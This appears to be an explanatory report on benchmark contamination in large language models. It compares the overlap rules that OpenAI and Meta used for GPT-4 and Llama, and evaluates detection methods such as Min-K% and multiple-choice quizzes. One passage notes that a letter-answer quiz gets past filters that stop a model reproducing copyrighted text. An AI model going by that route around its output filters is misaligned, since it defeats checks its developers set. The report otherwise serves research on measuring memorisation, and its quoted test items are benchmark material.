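Meta's main results include BBH scores, so the score on each part of the test can be calculated. The 405B model scored 85.9 on the whole test. Subtracting the gain of 41.0 gives 44.9 for the clean 5 percent, so the other 95 percent must average about 88.1. The table shows the same calculation for all three model sizes.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
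| Whole test | 64.2 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Estimated gain | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| Clean 5% | 38.2 | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| Flagged 95% | 65.6 | 83.5 | 88.1 |

If the whole gain were inflation, a 405B model that had never seen BBH would score about 45 percent, no better than the 70B model. That is hard to believe, because the 405B model beat the 70B model by 53.8 to 41.4 on MATH, where the rule flagged almost nothing and there was no estimated gain.

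More likely, the clean questions are of a different kind. According to Kearns, BBH includes up to 250 questions from each subtask. Five percent of the test is about 326 questions, or little more than one subtask's worth. Chance could move a score on 326 questions by about 5 points either way, which is too little to explain this gap, but one or two hard subtasks could explain it.

BBH's design makes such a split likely, because the questions in a task often share most of their wording. In the task on closing brackets, for example, the instruction in the question quoted in *Failures Pave the Way* (2023) includes the eight-word run "making sure that the parentheses are closed properly". A single web page quoting one such question puts that run in the corpus. The full instruction has 14 words, so if ten brackets follow it, more than half of the question matches, even if that sequence of brackets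 has never appeared anywhere.

Two other tasks, on logical deduction and on tracking shuffled objects, come in several versions that differ in the number of objects. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) gives this as the reason a common copy of BBH has 27 tasks instead of 23. Together these versions make up nearly a quarter of BBH's questions.

Other tasks consist mostly of arbitrary content. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that asks the model to sort a list of words alphabetically and another that asks it to work out a multi-step sum. Random words and numbers rarely form an 8-gram that appears elsewhere, so these questions would tend to count as clean.

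The scores fit this explanation. Kazemi and colleagues count eight BBH tasks with only two possible answers, where guessing gives about 50 percent. The 8B model scored 38 percent on the clean questions, so those questions probably come mostly from tasks with more options or free-form answers, such as sorting and arithmetic. Meta has not published a breakdown by task, so this is an inference.

Singh and colleagues found a significant gain on BBH for all seven of the older models they studied, including three trained on The Pile, which ends in 2020, two years before BBH came out. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched The Pile for 1,000 BBH questions, using every 50-character stretch that starts at a new word. No question had 80 percent or more of its stretches in the corpus, and only seven had between 20 and 80 percent. A model can therefore show a "gain" on BBH when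 its training data contained practically none of the test. Some BBH tasks may reuse older material, but probably not enough to explain the gain.

The thresholds are further evidence of this. With the longest-match rule, the best threshold for BBH in those older models was only about 5 percent of an item's tokens. Kazemi and colleagues put the average BBH question at 700 characters, or roughly 175 tokens, so a matching phrase of about nine tokens was enough to flag a typical question.

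None of this rules out real contamination. Llama 3's data runs to the end of 2023, more than a year after BBH's release. Code makes up 17 percent of its tokens, and BBH's files are on GitHub. OpenAI also found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data. In a web crawl from January 2025, Xu and colleagues found near-complete matches for 14 of their 1,000 BBH questions and partial matches for another 357. The best test would compare flagged and clean questions within each task, which would remove most of the difference in difficulty. Until someone with access to the corpus does that, the 41 points are better read as a gap between two kinds of question than as an estimate of how much contamination inflated the score.

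### BoolQ and its Wikipedia passages

The rule flagged 96 percent of BoolQ, which the test's format is enough to explain. Clark and colleagues report that questions average 8.9 tokens and the accompanying Wikipedia passages average 108. If the training data contains the passage but not the question, about 92 percent of an average item's tokens still match. Nearly any threshold would flag that item, even though the model has never seen the question or its yes-or-no answer. This assumes that Meta searched for the passage along with the question, as the high share suggests.

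OpenAI had already run into this problem with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues checked matches by hand for three other tests built on passages: QuAC, DROP and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In every match they checked, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. On BoolQ, their rule flagged 1,955 of 3,270 questions. GPT-3 got 75.8 percent of those right and 76.3 percent of the rest, so the matches did not visibly help.

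Llama 3 does show a gain on BoolQ, of about 4 points. If Meta used the same 3,270 questions, the clean subset has about 130. For a model that is right 85 percent of the time, the margin of error on 130 questions is about 6 points, so a 4-point gap could be chance. Meta says it left out results that were not significant, so it may have used more questions or a different test of significance. The similar gains at all three model sizes add little evidence that the effect is real, because all three models answered the same few clean questions.

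The clean passages may also be unusual in ways that make them harder to read as well as harder to match. Some may come from articles that Wikipedia's editors have since rewritten, and others may contain lists or figures that break up the matching runs.

The BoolQ row is therefore good evidence of input contamination but provides almost no information about label contamination. The published files pair each question with its answer, so Meta may have trained Llama 3 on some of those pairs too. To find out, Meta would have to search for the question and its label without the passage.

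### HellaSwag, where the source page contains the answer

HellaSwag's gain of 14 to 15 points looks more like real inflation than BoolQ's gain of 4. Both tests take text from the web, but BoolQ's passages come without the label, while the correct answer to a HellaSwag question is the text that followed in the source. A model trained on the source WikiHow article has therefore seen the question with its correct ending. Google found that a little extra training on related pages raised Gemini's HellaSwag score.

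The scoring method may add to the gap. Evaluators often score HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the four endings, instead of asking it to name a letter. Singh and colleagues suggest that training on phrases from the right ending, even in unrelated documents, can then raise that ending's probability. The wrong endings are machine-written, so they are less likely to benefit. When Singh and colleagues counted only matches within the right ending, overlap better predicted which questions the models got right. However, they doubt that all such matches count as contamination.

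Differences in difficulty could still explain part of the gain. Brown and colleagues checked for this on PiQA by comparing models of different sizes. GPT-3 did 3 points worse on the clean questions, but so did a model 25 times smaller, which had far less capacity to memorise. They concluded that the flagged questions were probably easier. Llama 3's gains on PiQA and HellaSwag are also nearly the same at 8 billion parameters as at 405 billion. The check is not conclusive, because a larger model can memorise more but has less room to benefit if it already answers most questions correctly, and these two effects could cancel out.

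## Why do overlap counts for MMLU and ARC-Challenge disagree?

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that about 0.6 percent of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. Four months later Meta searched the training data for Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3. It flagged 2,180 of the 14,042 MMLU questions it checked, or 15.5 percent, and 10.9 percent matched almost completely. In 2024 Meta's new rule for Llama 3 flagged so much of MMLU that the company could not use the result. The three searches used different methods, and the training data may also have differed by this much.

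### Four rules for the same question

The table sets out the rules that OpenAI and Meta used, with the share of each test that they flagged.

| Model | Shortest match | How much of the item must match | Options and answer | MMLU flagged | ARC-Challenge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 8 to 13 words, depending on the test (12 for ARC-Challenge) | One match is enough | Not stated | not tested | 2.7% |
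| GPT-4 (2023) | 50 letters or digits | One of three random stretches | Answer ignored, options sometimes ignored | about 0.6% | about 3.4% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 10 to 50 tokens, with up to four mismatches (50 for MMLU) | 20% of tokens, or 80% for a heavy match | Item searched as the model receives it, so probably with options | 15.5% | not published |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8 tokens | A share chosen for each test, not published | Not stated; the method Meta followed adds the correct option | too much to use | not listed |

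For GPT-3, OpenAI set the match length so that about 95 percent of a test's items were at least that long, within limits of 8 and 13 words. OpenAI had meant to remove test items before training, but a bug left long documents such as books unfiltered. Retraining would have cost too much, so it counted the remaining overlap after training. On ARC-Challenge, it flagged 31 of 1,144 questions. GPT-3 got 45.2 percent of the flagged questions right and 51.8 percent of the others, but 31 questions are too few to show whether memory helped.

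Meta's rule for Llama 2, like its later rule for Llama 3, measures the share of a test item's tokens that lie in runs matching the training text. A run may differ from the training text in up to four places, but not in its first ten tokens. Because short runs can come from unrelated documents, Meta repeated the search with minimum run lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. For each test that seemed to benefit from contamination, it published the result for the longest minimum at which the benefit still showed. On MMLU that was 50 tokens, or roughly 200 characters. Meta published figures only for HellaSwag and MMLU, so Llama 2 has no published count for ARC-Challenge.

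Singh and colleagues note that even OpenAI used different rules for GPT-3 and GPT-4. They also report that Google's rule for PaLM flagged an item if more than 70 percent of its 8-grams appeared in the training data.

The invented question about the bag of crisps shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the whole training corpus contains just one page related to it, a worksheet that asks:

> Why does a sealed bag of crisps swell as a bus carries it up a steep road?

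The test item has "mountain" where the worksheet has "steep", and the worksheet gives no options. Counting each word as one token, the four rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | What matches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 15 words in a row, with 12 needed | Contaminated |
| GPT-4 | 48 characters in a row, with 50 needed | Clean |
| Llama 2, runs of at least 10 tokens | The whole question, about 40% of the item with its options | Contaminated, but not heavily |
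| Llama 2, runs of at least 50 tokens | Nothing, because the item has only 40 words | Clean |
| Llama 3 | 15 of the 25 words in the question and correct option, or 60% | Contaminated if the threshold is 60% or lower |

The corpus is the same in every row. The worksheet is plainly a copy of the question, so the two "clean" verdicts are false negatives. A looser rule would catch the copy but would also flag more harmless phrases.

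Real tests show the same spread. On HellaSwag, OpenAI's rule flagged 1.5 percent of the questions for GPT-3, while Meta's rules flagged 26 percent for Llama 2 and 85 percent for Llama 3. Part of that rise may come from more actual overlap, since the later corpora were larger and newer, but these figures cannot show how much.

Singh and colleagues looked for the best settings by applying several overlap rules to the same two training corpora, with runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On nearly all of their 13 tests, rules that required runs longer than 8 tokens missed items that appeared to have raised scores, as did rules that ignored text appearing only a few times in the corpus. They judged the rules by estimated performance gain, which can make easy questions look contaminated, so the case for short runs is weaker than these results suggest. Meta's experience with Llama 3 is a clear reason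 not to use short runs for MMLU.

### One rule, several corpora

We can measure how much the training data affects overlap counts only by applying the same matching rule to different corpora. Xu and colleagues made this possible with Infini-gram mini, a search tool that covers 46 terabytes of public text. It stores the text in a type of compressed index common in genetics, which lets it count any string within seconds without reading the whole corpus.

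From each test question they take every 50-character stretch that starts at a new word, and calculate

η = stretches found in the corpus ÷ all stretches in the question

A question is "clean" if η is below 20 percent, "suspicious" from 20 to 80 percent and "dirty" at 80 percent or above. Meta used these thresholds for Llama 2. The search covers only the question, not the options or the answer, and a difference of one letter or in capitalization breaks a match.

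The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page, lists the share of dirty questions in each corpus. Its figures differ slightly from those in the original paper, which gives 27.7 percent for MMLU in DCLM-baseline.

| Corpus | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | BBH | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 13.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | not tested |
| DCLM-baseline (text up to 2022) | 28.4% | 34.1% | 0.1% | not tested |
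| Six Common Crawl releases from 2025 | 9.0–13.5% | 3.1–11.9% | 1.4–3.2% | not tested |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. DCLM-baseline is a 17-terabyte selection of the better pages from about a decade of its crawls.

Under the same rule, the share of ARC-Challenge that counts as dirty is 19 times higher in DCLM-baseline than in The Pile. MMLU is the more contaminated of the two tests in The Pile, but ARC-Challenge is the more contaminated in DCLM-baseline. So two developers could run the same search and report very different figures just because they had collected different web pages.

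MMLU already had a 13.2 percent overlap with The Pile, whose text ends in the year MMLU came out. Most of those matches therefore probably come from the exam pages where Hendrycks and colleagues' students found the questions, not from copies of the benchmark. By contrast, BBH's tasks were mostly written as benchmark tasks, and they hardly appear in any corpus until after their release.

A single 2025 release of Common Crawl contains less of MMLU than DCLM-baseline does, but each release is one snapshot, about half the size of DCLM-baseline, so the difference doesn't show that the web contains less of the test than it used to. A developer who combines many snapshots will collect more of the test unless they filter the questions out.

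Snapshots also vary by chance. Overlap with ARC-Challenge fell from 11.9 percent in one release to 4.0 percent in the next, and overlap with GSM8K rose from 0.7 to 74.2 percent between two others. When Xu and colleagues traced the GSM8K matches in an earlier snapshot, most came from one dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A crawler that happens to save one such page can pick up much of a test at once.

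BoolQ is missing because Xu and colleagues did not include it in their 24 tests. For tests built on a passage, they search for the passage and not the question, so a BoolQ figure would mainly show how much of Wikipedia a corpus contains. The figure for SQuAD, which also uses Wikipedia passages, is 2.8 percent in The Pile and 40.1 percent in DCLM-baseline.

For the other tests, the answer often appears with the question. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to look for the answer in the text around a match for each dirty item. Across all tests, it found the exact question and answer together for 82.6 percent of dirty items in DCLM-baseline and 58 percent in the first crawl of 2025. It classified only 1 to 3 percent as false matches. Much of the overlap in public corpora is therefore label contamination, which an OpenAI-style search cannot detect because it ignores answers.

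### Why the rule does not explain GPT-4's 0.6 percent

Xu and colleagues' counts make it possible to estimate what OpenAI's rule for GPT-4 would have found in the same public corpora. If a share η of a question's stretches is in the corpus, the chance that at least one of OpenAI's three random stretches matches is

P = 1 − (1 − η)³

OpenAI's rule has a 99 percent chance of flagging a question that barely counts as dirty (η = 0.8) and a 49 percent chance of flagging one that barely counts as suspicious (η = 0.2). In The Pile, 133 of 1,000 sampled MMLU questions were dirty and 57 were suspicious, so the rule should have flagged at least 133 × 0.99 + 57 × 0.49, or about 160 of the 1,000 (16 percent). The same calculation gives at least 34 percent for DCLM-baseline and 19 percent for the first crawl of 2025.

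The estimate is rough. OpenAI removed spaces before counting 50 characters, so each stretch covers a little more text and is slightly harder to match. It also ignored punctuation, which makes matching easier. Both differences are far too small to explain a drop from 16 percent to 0.6 percent.

The difference between OpenAI's matching rule and the one used for Llama 2 cannot explain the disagreement in overlap counts. Meta's figure of 15.5 percent counts only matches of at least 50 tokens. A match that long covers about 200 characters, so it usually contains several 50-character stretches that OpenAI's search could have found. On the same corpus, OpenAI's rule would probably have flagged most of the questions that Meta's did.

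Either GPT-4's training data contained much less of MMLU than the public corpora do, or OpenAI's search missed text for a reason OpenAI did not describe. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed MMLU questions before training, as it did with HellaSwag's validation questions. OpenAI's overlap figure for ARC-Challenge, 3.4 percent, is close to the overlap in unfiltered web text. OpenAI may therefore have removed MMLU questions but not ARC-Challenge questions, though it has never confirmed this.

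### A web search in place of the training data

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, used the web as a stand-in for training data that developers keep private. They joined each question to its correct answer, searched Bing for the combined text, and checked whether Common Crawl had saved the pages that came up. They then compared the pages with the combined text using METEOR, a machine translation score that allows for small insertions and different word forms. Roughly speaking, a match needed three quarters of the words, close together and in much the same order.

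| Test | Questions checked | Flagged | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13,987 | 29.1% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 28.7% | 4.5% | 24.1% |

These figures, from a search that ran to October 2023, are close to the dirty rates in DCLM-baseline, although the two methods have little in common. A smaller web-search study, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), put MMLU at 13.8 percent.

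Li and colleagues checked their method against Meta's figures for Llama 2. They flagged 9.7 percent of MMLU, close to the 11 percent that Meta had found to match heavily. The agreement is partly luck. For Llama models they searched only pages from 2017 to 2020, but Llama 2's pre-training data runs to September 2022, so they should have found clearly less than Meta did. The rise from 9.7 to 29.1 percent suggests that exam questions spread quickly online.

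They also tested whether 15 models scored higher on the flagged questions. The models included Llama 1 and Llama 2 but not Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. On ARC-Challenge, 12 of the 15 scored higher on flagged questions than on clean ones. The largest Llama 2 base model got 56.3 percent of the flagged questions right and 45.6 percent of the clean ones.

That is only thin evidence of score inflation. With at most 336 flagged questions, chance alone could move a score by 5 or 6 points, and the Llama models had fewer flagged questions because their search period was shorter. Some of the results are also hard to explain by memorised answers. The largest Llama 2 chat model did 9.9 points better on all flagged questions, but only 2.7 points better on those that appeared online with their answers. Meta's own analysis of Llama 2 found no sign that overlap had helped on ARC-Challenge.

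On MMLU, 13 of the 15 models did slightly worse on flagged questions. When the answer was also online, models scored between 2.1 points lower and 2.8 points higher than on clean questions. When only the question was online, every model did worse, in one case by 15 points. Li and colleagues suggest that these questions are harder, which would explain why nobody had posted a solution. If so, difficulty affects these comparisons at least as much as memorization does, as it probably does in Meta's figures for BBH.

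Meta found an effect on MMLU. The largest Llama 2 model answered 78.2 percent of the heavily matched questions correctly and 68.0 percent of the clean ones. But there were so few heavily matched questions that its overall score, 68.9 percent, was only 0.9 points above its clean score. Even if memorization caused all of that difference, 15.5 percent contamination would have inflated the score by less than one point.

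### How much of the gap could come from the rule alone

Changing only the threshold can shift an MMLU overlap count by almost as much as the 15-point gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7 percent of the sampled MMLU questions had at least 80 percent of their stretches in the corpus, and 41.9 percent had at least 20 percent. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 percent raises the HellaSwag count from zero to 34 percent.

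Meta's matching rule required runs of 50 tokens for Llama 2 but only 8 for Llama 3. That change could account for the entire difference between their MMLU results, so the results do not show whether Llama 3's training data contained more of the test. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 probably does reflect different training data, whether because of filtering or the choice of web pages, since OpenAI's rule was loose enough to find most of what Meta found. There are no counts to compare for Claude and Gemini.

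Some newer reports measure contamination as a share of the training data rather than of the test, which makes it look far rarer. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, found text matching MMLU in 0.0098 percent of its documents and calls this a minor overlap. In a corpus of 346 million documents, that share amounts to 33,922, more than two for every question in MMLU's test set. Those documents might contain the whole test or the same few questions repeated many times. Only 17 documents matched ARC, but a single document can hold an entire benchmark. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) also reports shares of documents and tokens in the training data. Such figures help a developer decide what to delete, but they do not show how much of a test has leaked.

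A common protocol would have to count test items, using the same version of each test. It would search for the question, the options and the answer separately, so that a Wikipedia passage or a question without its answer would not count the same as a full leak. Some developers already do part of this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, splits each item into question, answer and passage, and gives rare phrases more weight than common ones. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, made up 84.6 percent of the matches it found in the models' training data.

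Developers would also need to publish results for several match lengths and thresholds, since any single setting can miss contamination or overstate it. For MMLU, they could count only the longest match in each item, as Singh and colleagues recommend. They would also have to search post-training data.

The easiest improvement would be for each developer to run its search on a public corpus such as The Pile as well as on its own data. If OpenAI's program found 16 percent of MMLU there, the 0.6 percent it found for GPT-4 would be good evidence that GPT-4's training data was cleaner. If it found only 1 percent, the search method would explain the low figure. The results would show how far developers' figures can be compared, and no developer would have to reveal any training text.

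## What happened when GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 took the same detection tests?

The developers' overlap figures cannot be used to compare model families. An alternative is to give several models the same tests for signs of memorisation, without examining their training data. In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) applied five detection methods to GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B, but did not test Gemini. One sentence in their results names Claude 3 Haiku, but the introduction and the results table both name Sonnet.

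The tests used eight datasets. Six were current benchmarks: MMLU, BBH, ARC-Challenge, DROP, HumanEval and GSM8K. The other two, AG News and IMDB, were older sets that detection researchers had often used. AG News has news articles to sort by topic, and IMDB has film reviews to label as positive or negative.

The tests do not support a ranking of the three families. The methods gave conflicting results, and none reliably detected contamination that the team had introduced on purpose.

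### Ticks that do not mean contamination

A table in the paper's appendix lists 38 datasets, with ticks under LLaMA 3, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and GPT-4. A tick means that people commonly use the dataset to evaluate that model, not that the dataset was in the model's training data.

BoolQ, for example, has a tick under Llama 3 and crosses under the other three models because Meta regularly reports BoolQ scores. BoolQ was not among the eight datasets that Samuel and colleagues tested. MMLU and BBH have ticks under all four models because all four developers report scores on them. Gemini Pro has a column even though the researchers ran no tests on it.

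For four of the detection methods, the table also shows which datasets the methods' inventors had tried them on. They had tried none of the four on BBH or ARC-Challenge, and only one on MMLU. So the study mostly used these methods on tests for which nobody had shown that they work.

### How the five methods work

Two of the methods need the probability that a model gives to each token, so Samuel and colleagues could run them only on the Llama models.

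Min-K% looks at the words a model finds most surprising. The investigator computes the probability of every token given the tokens before it, keeps the least probable K percent (20 percent in this study), and averages their logarithms:

score = average of log p(token | preceding tokens), over the least probable K% of tokens

In the invented question about the bag of crisps, that means about three of the 17 words, perhaps "crisps", "swell" and "mountain". Repeated training on the question would make those words less surprising and raise the score. However, the method sets no threshold, so an investigator with one model and one test can't tell what score indicates contamination.

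The canonical-order test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. A model that was never trained on the published file should show no such preference. Samuel and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset, split them into ten groups, and compared the published order in each group with 25 random shuffles. The resulting p-value is the probability of a preference at least this strong if the model had no knowledge of the order. As *Excess Separability* points out, the test can detect only a dataset that leaked as a file. It misses questions that reached the training data one at a time, reworded, or in another layout.

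In guided completion, the investigator gives the model the dataset's name, the split (training or test questions) and the opening of an item, and asks for the rest. The investigator then repeats the request without naming the dataset. If the model has memorised the dataset, naming it should bring the continuation closer to the original. The study measured closeness with ROUGE-L, which reflects how many words two texts share in the same order, and reported a p-value for the difference between the two requests. It also used GPT-4 to judge whether each continuation was an exact or near match. It tested only ten items per split.

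In the word-perturbation quiz, a model has to pick the original test item from several versions. Golchin and Surdeanu, who had also devised guided completion, describe the quiz in *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025). Another model writes three versions of the item, replacing some words with synonyms. The original and the three rewrites become options A to D, and option E is "none of the provided options". Because the answer is a single letter, the quiz can get past filters that stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text.

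Models tend to favour certain letters, so Golchin and Surdeanu first run a quiz in which all four versions are rewrites. They then place the original only in positions that the model rarely chose, and adjust for chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of originals the model picks, and pₑ is how often it picks the same position when no original is there. If a model picks the original 60 percent of the time when it is in position B, and picks B 15 percent of the time when the original is absent, then κ = 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 53 percent, and contamination is estimated at 53 to 60 percent. Samuel and colleagues instead put the original in a random position and report the raw share of correct answers.

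They devised the local-order quiz themselves. A model is given one item from a dataset and must pick which of four others came next in the file. Guessing is right about 25 percent of the time. The task is hard because a model may have been exposed to every item without retaining their order.

### The word quiz ranks the families differently on different tests

Each figure below is the share of 100 questions for which the model picked the original wording. Guessing among the first four options gives 25 percent.

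| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68% | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| BBH | 65% | 48% | 48% | 33% |
| ARC-Challenge (test questions) | 76% | 48% | 41% | 25% |
| DROP (test questions) | 57% | 53% | 38% | 38% |
| GSM8K (test questions) | 72% | 91% | 70% | 62% |
| HumanEval | 83% | 90% | 85% | 75% |

The MMLU results alone suggest that GPT-4 had memorised a lot of the test and Claude almost none of it, but on GSM8K Claude's figure is 19 points higher than GPT-4's. Chance can move each figure by up to 10 points, which is too little to explain either gap.

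The scores on GSM8K's training questions make it hard to believe that the reversal arose because Claude's training data contained more of GSM8K and less of MMLU. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on some of those questions but found few of the test questions in its data. If the quiz measured exposure, GPT-4 should do better on the training questions, but it scored 72 percent on both sets. Claude scored 90 and 91 percent.

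A more likely explanation is that the models can tell natural wording from unnatural wording. With a few words replaced, the crisps question might become "Why does a closed sack of crisps expand as a coach transports it up a mountain road?" A careful reader would pick the original without having seen either version before. Samuel and colleagues suspect this too, because accuracy was high for almost every dataset. The position correction would not have solved the problem, because the quiz that measures position bias contains only rewrites, with no naturally worded original for the models to prefer.

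Scores also depend on how often a model chooses the "none" option, which the instructions tell it to pick if it does not know the dataset or the answer. A model that often picks "none" can score below 25 percent, while one that always guesses cannot fall far below that. Claude's 29 percent on MMLU might therefore reflect a tendency to choose "none" as much as unfamiliarity with the benchmark. The published table does not show how often each model chose it.

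The local-order quiz doesn't use rewrites, and its scores on the six current benchmarks were mostly close to chance. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 24 percent, Claude 21 percent and Llama 3 23 percent. GPT-4's highest scores were 36 percent, on HumanEval and on GSM8K's training questions. Both sets were partly in GPT-4's training data, so these two scores may reflect real contamination. But they are weak evidence, because a few scores this high would occur by chance among so many comparisons.

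IMDB was the exception, at 65 percent for Claude and 86 percent for Llama 3 on the test reviews. Samuel and colleagues take this as a sign of contamination. But neighbouring reviews in the file are often about the same film, so a model can guess which review comes next from the text alone.

### Three low p-values where chance predicts two

Guided completion produced 39 p-values, 13 for each of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. If no model had memorised any of the datasets, about two of the 39 would still fall below 0.05. Three did: GPT-4 on the ARC-Challenge test questions (0.03) and the IMDB test reviews (0.01), and Llama 3 on the IMDB test reviews (0.01). If the tests were independent, three or more such results would occur by chance almost a third of the time. IMDB is the best candidate for real memorisation because two of the three results concern it.

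The paper's text reports that the p-values suggest contamination of BBH for GPT-4 and of HumanEval for Claude. In the table, however, those values are 0.10 and 0.06, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The text does not mention GPT-4's lower p-value on ARC-Challenge. Even at a looser threshold of 0.10, only three of the 27 results on the six current benchmarks qualify, and about 2.7 would be expected by chance. The text also counts IMDB as possibly contaminated for all three models, but Claude's completion p-values there are 0.08 and 0.36.

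Samuel and colleagues write that exact and near matches revealed no contamination in the newer benchmarks. The table does show one exact match for GPT-4 on ARC-Challenge and one near match on GSM8K, but both were on training questions, not test questions.

Six of Claude's 13 p-values are 0.96 or higher, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. If the test is one-sided, as these values suggest, naming the dataset made Claude's continuations less like the original. Claude may have declined to reproduce the text or added comments of its own. Either would hide memorisation, so the comparison between model families is less fair, and Claude's high p-values are not evidence of cleaner training data.

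### A model contaminated on purpose

To test whether the detection methods work, Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on known shares of the six current benchmarks. They kept the questions word for word but replaced the answers with step-by-step solutions written by Llama 2, as developers often do in post-training. They put four neighbouring items in each training example to preserve some of the order, and trained on the data three times.

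The table gives each result before and after the fine-tuning. If a method works, quiz scores should rise and p-values should fall where the share is above zero, and the other results should not change.

| Questions | Share included | Word quiz | Completion p-value | Order-test p-value | Min-K% as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, test | 100% | 29% → 33% | 0.09 → 0.48 | 0.99 → 0.81 | 7.40 → 5.46 |
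| BBH | 100% | 33% → 38% | 0.05 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 8.40 → 4.47 |
| ARC-Challenge, training | 50% | 27% → 29% | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.15 → 0.33 | 7.72 → 5.94 |
| ARC-Challenge, test | 0% | 25% → 31% | 0.15 → 0.04 | 0.80 → 0.57 | 7.72 → 5.99 |
| DROP, training | 50% | 29% → 29% | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 6.04 → 4.28 |
| DROP, test | 0% | 38% → 33% | 0.45 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.30 | 5.50 → 4.07 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 75% → 76% | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.36 | 6.88 → 5.16 |
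| GSM8K, training | 25% | 60% → 37% | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.61 → 0.28 | 7.87 → 6.12 |
| GSM8K, test | 0% | 62% → 57% | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 7.88 → 6.23 |

The word-quiz score rose by four points, well within chance, after training on every MMLU question, and fell by 23 points after training on a quarter of GSM8K's training questions. Guided completion gave a "significant" result for ARC-Challenge's test questions, although they were not in the fine-tuning data, and missed MMLU and BBH, which were there in full. The local-order quiz did no better, with its score on HumanEval falling from 28 to 14 percent.

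The order test gave its strongest result, 0.00 on BBH, before the fine-tuning. Llama 2 may have had BBH questions in its original training data, but the result could also come from the way BBH's files group questions by task. If the sample kept that grouping, the published order would be easier to predict than a shuffled one, even for a model that had never seen it. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, raise a similar doubt about using the test for coding and reasoning tasks.

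The printed Min-K% values have probably lost a minus sign, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If so, a fall in the printed values means that the text became more probable, as it should after a model trains on it. Samuel and colleagues call it surprising that all the values fell, because they expected training to make the text more probable. The two benchmarks included in full changed most, and in each of the three pairs the split with included questions changed slightly more than the one without.

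That would still not give an outsider a usable test. The test splits left out of the fine-tuning changed nearly as much as the training splits, probably because the model had learned the style of the questions. An outsider also can't compare the model with a copy from before the contamination. The missing sign also matters for Llama 3, because the paper cites Min-K% and the order test as possible evidence that Llama 3 trained on BBH. A high printed Min-K% value would mean that BBH was less familiar to the model than most of the other datasets, and the order test's p-value was 0.11, which is weak evidence.

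Three training passes may have left no lasting memory of the exact wording, in which case the tests were right to find none. They would still be poor tests for contamination, because they would have missed text that was in the training data.

The methods did not agree with one another either. Across all models and datasets, the rank correlation between Min-K% and the word quiz was 0.32, and the other nine correlations lay between −0.20 and 0.10. If the Min-K% scores are missing their minus sign, even the 0.32 is a disagreement, because models did better on the quiz where the text was less probable. A model could remember the wording of a question but not its place in the file, so Samuel and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the methods cannot all be right. Still, nobody can combine such results into one estimate of contamination.

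### How much could ten or 100 questions reveal?

A negative result may mean only that the test was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest contaminated share that a detection method is likely to notice:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions tested, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. The constant is set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection. The formula was unreliable for small samples in experiments by Shihab and colleagues, so it is only a rough guide.

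OpenAI found 25 percent of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. Guided completion, which used ten items, could detect that share only if seen items scored about three standard deviations above unseen ones. With the 100 items used in the quizzes, a gap of one standard deviation would be enough, though that is still large. For MMLU, the sample is far too small. OpenAI flagged 0.6 percent of its questions, so 100 random questions would include fewer than one flagged question on average.

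Samuel and colleagues also note that no method found the 21 percent of DROP that OpenAI had flagged. This may not be a failure of the methods, because OpenAI's search probably matched DROP's Wikipedia passages rather than its questions.

### Why membership inference often detects topic or date

Min-K%, guided completion and the word quiz are all membership inference methods, which use a model's outputs or probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. Researchers rate such methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

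To measure AUC, a researcher needs texts that were in the training data and texts that were not, and the choice of texts can determine the result. A popular collection called WikiMIA uses Wikipedia text from before 2017 as the training texts and text from after 2023 as the texts that were not in the training data. The later texts mention new people and events, which any older model predicts less well. *Excess Separability* describes a simple check in which a classifier sorted WikiMIA's texts with about 86 percent accuracy without using the model under study. A detection method could therefore do well on this collection without detecting any memorisation.

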